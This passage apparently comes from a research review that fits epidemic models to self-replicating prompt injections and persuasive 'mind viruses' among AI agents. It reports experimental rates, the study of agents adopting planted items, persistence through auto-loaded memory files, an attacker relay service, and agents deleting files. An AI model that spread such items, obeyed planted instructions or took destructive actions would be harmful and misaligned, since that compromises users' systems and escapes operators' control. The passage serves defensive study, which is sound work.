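*Share-Borne AI Virus* also warns that resetting an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak. It tests a defence that acts before an assistant saves anything, in which a classifier judges whether instructions in the assistant's notes seem to come from someone other than the user. The classifier caught every infected set of notes from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 sets that contained legitimate instructions. When asked a more general question, it missed four out of five false beliefs that came without an instruction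 to spread them. This screening lowers p in the equations but leaves the infected files in circulation.

### Assistants that share only documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates several of these quantities. Its experiments simulated 36 small groups of people, half in workplaces such as customer support and half in private settings such as social gatherings. Each person had an assistant with its own memory, and each group had 3 to 12 assistants. The assistants could not message one another, and they read or wrote files only when their users asked. Each run began with one infected file. The items in these files ranged from a preference for a soft drink to instructions to run an attacker's software, and further runs used only items that threatened security.

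| Language model | Adoption per infected file read | Assistants infected, all kinds of item | Assistants infected, security-critical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 38% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 85% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 98% | 91% |

Assistants usually adopted the item once they read an infected file, but the files they read were often uninfected. When an uninfected assistant read a file, it had a 0.18 to 0.55 chance of being infected, depending on the language model. This chance depended on how often infected assistants reproduced the item in the files they wrote. Infected assistants running on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 83–86% of their files, and those running on the other two models did so about half as often.

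In the file-pool equations, halving the probability that an agent reproduces an item (w) slows early growth exactly as much as halving the probability that it adopts the item (p). Luna's adoption probability was 31% lower than DeepSeek's, but the product of its adoption and reproduction probabilities was about 65% lower. A researcher who measured only adoption would miss much of the difference between the models.

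The rates also depended on a service run by the attacker. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent their new files to this service, which restored the full text. An operator could prevent this by blocking connections to unapproved hosts. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the service, 21% of assistants both adopted the item and passed it on. Infected assistants left the item out of 32% of their files at the first step of the chain and about 65% at the second and third steps. The figure for the third step rests on only about 14 files, but if transmission does fall along the chain, a model with a constant transmission rate can't reproduce it.

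### Steady growth

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports 12 runs with 30 assistants each, with every model tested on the same three groups. Each run began with three infected files and lasted up to 60 steps. The item reached 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 77–100% of those running on the other models. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps infected fewer than one other on average, because fewer susceptible assistants remained. Each estimate for the first 15 steps rests on only 19 to 30 infections.

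These numbers are far lower than the projection in *AgentWorm*, which assumes that each infected agent is in contact with five others in every cycle. Multiplying those five contacts by the measured success rates gives 2 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle, and the projection ends with about 95% of agents infected even for the most resistant model. The gap shows how much a projection depends on the assumed number of contacts, but it doesn't measure the projection's error because the two studies used different attacks.

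The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. Under the mean-field equation, the number of new infections is proportional to E(1 − E), which nearly triples as E rises from 10% to 50%. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes the steady growth to the limited rate at which assistants exchange files.

The task schedule probably explains much of it. Each assistant had a task only about once every ten steps, and the time of its first task correlated at 0.96 with the time of its infection. Infections could not arrive faster than assistants began work, whereas the SI model assumes that every link is always active. Measuring time in tasks completed could partly correct for this, but the order in which agents receive their first tasks would still matter.

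### Uneven spread

Of the 318 infected assistants in these runs, 53% infected no one, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Even in a model where all agents have the same number of neighbours and the same rates, the number each agent infects varies widely, because agents infected late have few others left to infect.

| | Infected agents that infect no one | Transmissions caused by the top 20% | Most agents infected by one agent |
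|---|---|---|---|
| SI model, any agent can infect any other | 50% | 65% | No fixed limit |
| SI model, large random graph with five neighbours each | 41% | 53% | 5 |
| 12 runs with 30 assistants | 53% | 69% | 19 |

The first two measures are therefore weak evidence against the SI model, at least in its well-mixed form. Better evidence comes from the assistants infected by step 30, which still had about 20 steps to spread the item. Of these, 43% infected no one, compared with a quarter to a third in the well-mixed model.

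The largest spreaders contradict the model most clearly. Three assistants infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. In a well-mixed SI model with three seeds among 30 agents, a seed infects about 2.5 others on average and has less than a one in 10,000 chance of infecting 12 or more. On a graph with five neighbours per agent, a seed can't infect more than five. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, no assistant infected more than three others and the top 20% of assistants caused 49% of transmissions, which could easily happen with identical agents.

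A single file could cause most of a run's infections. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, 14 directly over the next 41 steps and 8 more through the assistants it had infected. Most transmissions were much quicker, with a median of three steps from when a file was written to when it infected a reader. If all files dropped out of circulation at one constant rate that matched this median, only about one transmission in 13,000 would take as long as 41 steps. The file-pool equations would therefore need at least two kinds of file, one short-lived and one long-lived.

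Files also weaken the protection that resistant agents give to others. In another run, one assistant read an infected file without adopting the item, but three assistants later read the same file and adopted it. Those three and the 22 assistants infected downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. On the ring of grok-4.3 agents, by contrast, an agent that refused protected the agents beyond it.

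Which file an item starts in and who reads that file may matter more than the network's overall shape. In the 36 small groups, neither the clustering coefficient nor the average number of sharing partners predicted how many assistants became infected. All of those groups used random networks, so clustering could still matter in a company organised into teams.

### Items that survive a memory wipe

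*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied items that agents pass on by persuading one another. In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt contained a belief and a drive to spread it. That agent could only send messages, while the other five could also write code and keep notes. An agent counted as infected if its final notes clearly advocated the belief.

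Concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems generally spread better than belief in the supremacy of one country or of AI. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, few agents adopted any of the beliefs, because transmission usually failed at the second step. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from one persistent sender.

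The second experiment tested onward spread directly. An infected agent met an uninfected one, and each had ten turns to act or send messages. The software then wiped their contexts and kept only their files. Newly infected agents then met new, uninfected ones, with a fixed number of meetings at each step of the chain.

Four items made agents carry out actions ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Their success rate fell slightly at the second step and then stayed roughly constant. This supports using a fixed transmission rate, even for an item that must survive a memory wipe at every step.

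However, the rate depended on where an agent had saved the item. Most infected agents put it in a file that the software automatically loads into the system prompt, and 55% of their later meetings produced a new infection. The 12% that saved it elsewhere infected another agent in only 17% of meetings, usually because they never tried to pass the item on. Preventing agents from editing the automatically loaded file could therefore slow the spread considerably, if the agents that now use it would then behave like the others.

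Beliefs often changed as they passed between agents. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a general promise to treat the next agent as real. Another began as a claim about the dominance of American technology and ended as one about the importance of the Linux system the agents ran on. The share of agents infected at each step did not fall, so an SI curve could fit the spread well even as the harmful part of the message disappeared. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by contrast, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants in the small groups kept the harmful goal, but only 71% also kept a workable instruction to pass it on.

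### What a rate for each persona could absorb

Papadopoulos and colleagues varied the agents' instructions in the chain experiment, and giving each persona its own infection rate could account for some of the results. Agents with an empty identity file caught the items more easily than agents with the standard one, so they would need a higher rate. A short warning about ideas that promote their own spread brought the rate close to zero. The warning also worked in a test on Claude Haiku 4.5, where none of more than 150 texts chosen to overcome it spread beyond the first new agent.

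Warned agents refused the item and often also persuaded the infected agent to remove it from its files. A low adoption rate can't represent this, because the correction travels from the susceptible agent to the infected one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from the SI model even earlier, because the seed itself recovered. It deleted the item from its own instructions and warned its partner.

Giving agents coding tasks also reduced the spread, mainly because the tasks diverted infected agents from passing the item on. Tian and colleagues' two-rate equation, which ignores differences between senders, could fit a network of equally busy agents with a lower τ, but that value would wrongly imply that the agents were reluctant to adopt the item. The equation would then forecast poorly for a network that mixed busy and idle agents. A separate rate for each combination of sender and receiver would solve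 this problem but require many more measurements.

When the prompt described the contact as part of an agent social network, agents trusted the messages less and the items spread less. The model would therefore need a separate transmission rate for each channel if an agent read both a colleague's messages and a public forum.

Persona rates also can't distinguish agents that resist consistently from agents that resist by chance. In the larger runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one assistant on GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions of files without adopting the item. If each reading independently had a 69% chance of infecting the assistant, the rate measured for Luna in the small groups, an assistant would resist all six about once in 1,100 times. This is a single case, but it suggests that some assistants were reliably harder to infect than others on the same model.

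### From copying to spreading

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models could copy malicious instructions into the output of their tools. The company found the problem with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trains against models rewarded for resisting it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes attacks that worked through email, files and the messaging service Slack. In the email attack, an agent's reply passed the instruction to the recipient. In the file attack, the agent also deleted a folder of reports.

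All of this happened in simulated tool calls, and OpenAI saw no impact outside them. In each published example, one agent copies the instruction, but no second agent reads the copy and repeats it. The examples therefore show that an agent can expose people and systems outside its intended network, but R can't be estimated from them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI now includes self-replication in the attacks it uses to train its models, and expects future models to resist it better.

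Posts on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, suggest that agents can copy a request without spreading it to others. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the site's posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000, from some 400 accounts, that tried to make other agents adopt and repeat something. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the request and reposted it, but nobody else seems to have picked it up from them, and the reposts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. The SI model assumes that infected agents stay infected, in which case the agents that reposted the request would have kept exposing others.
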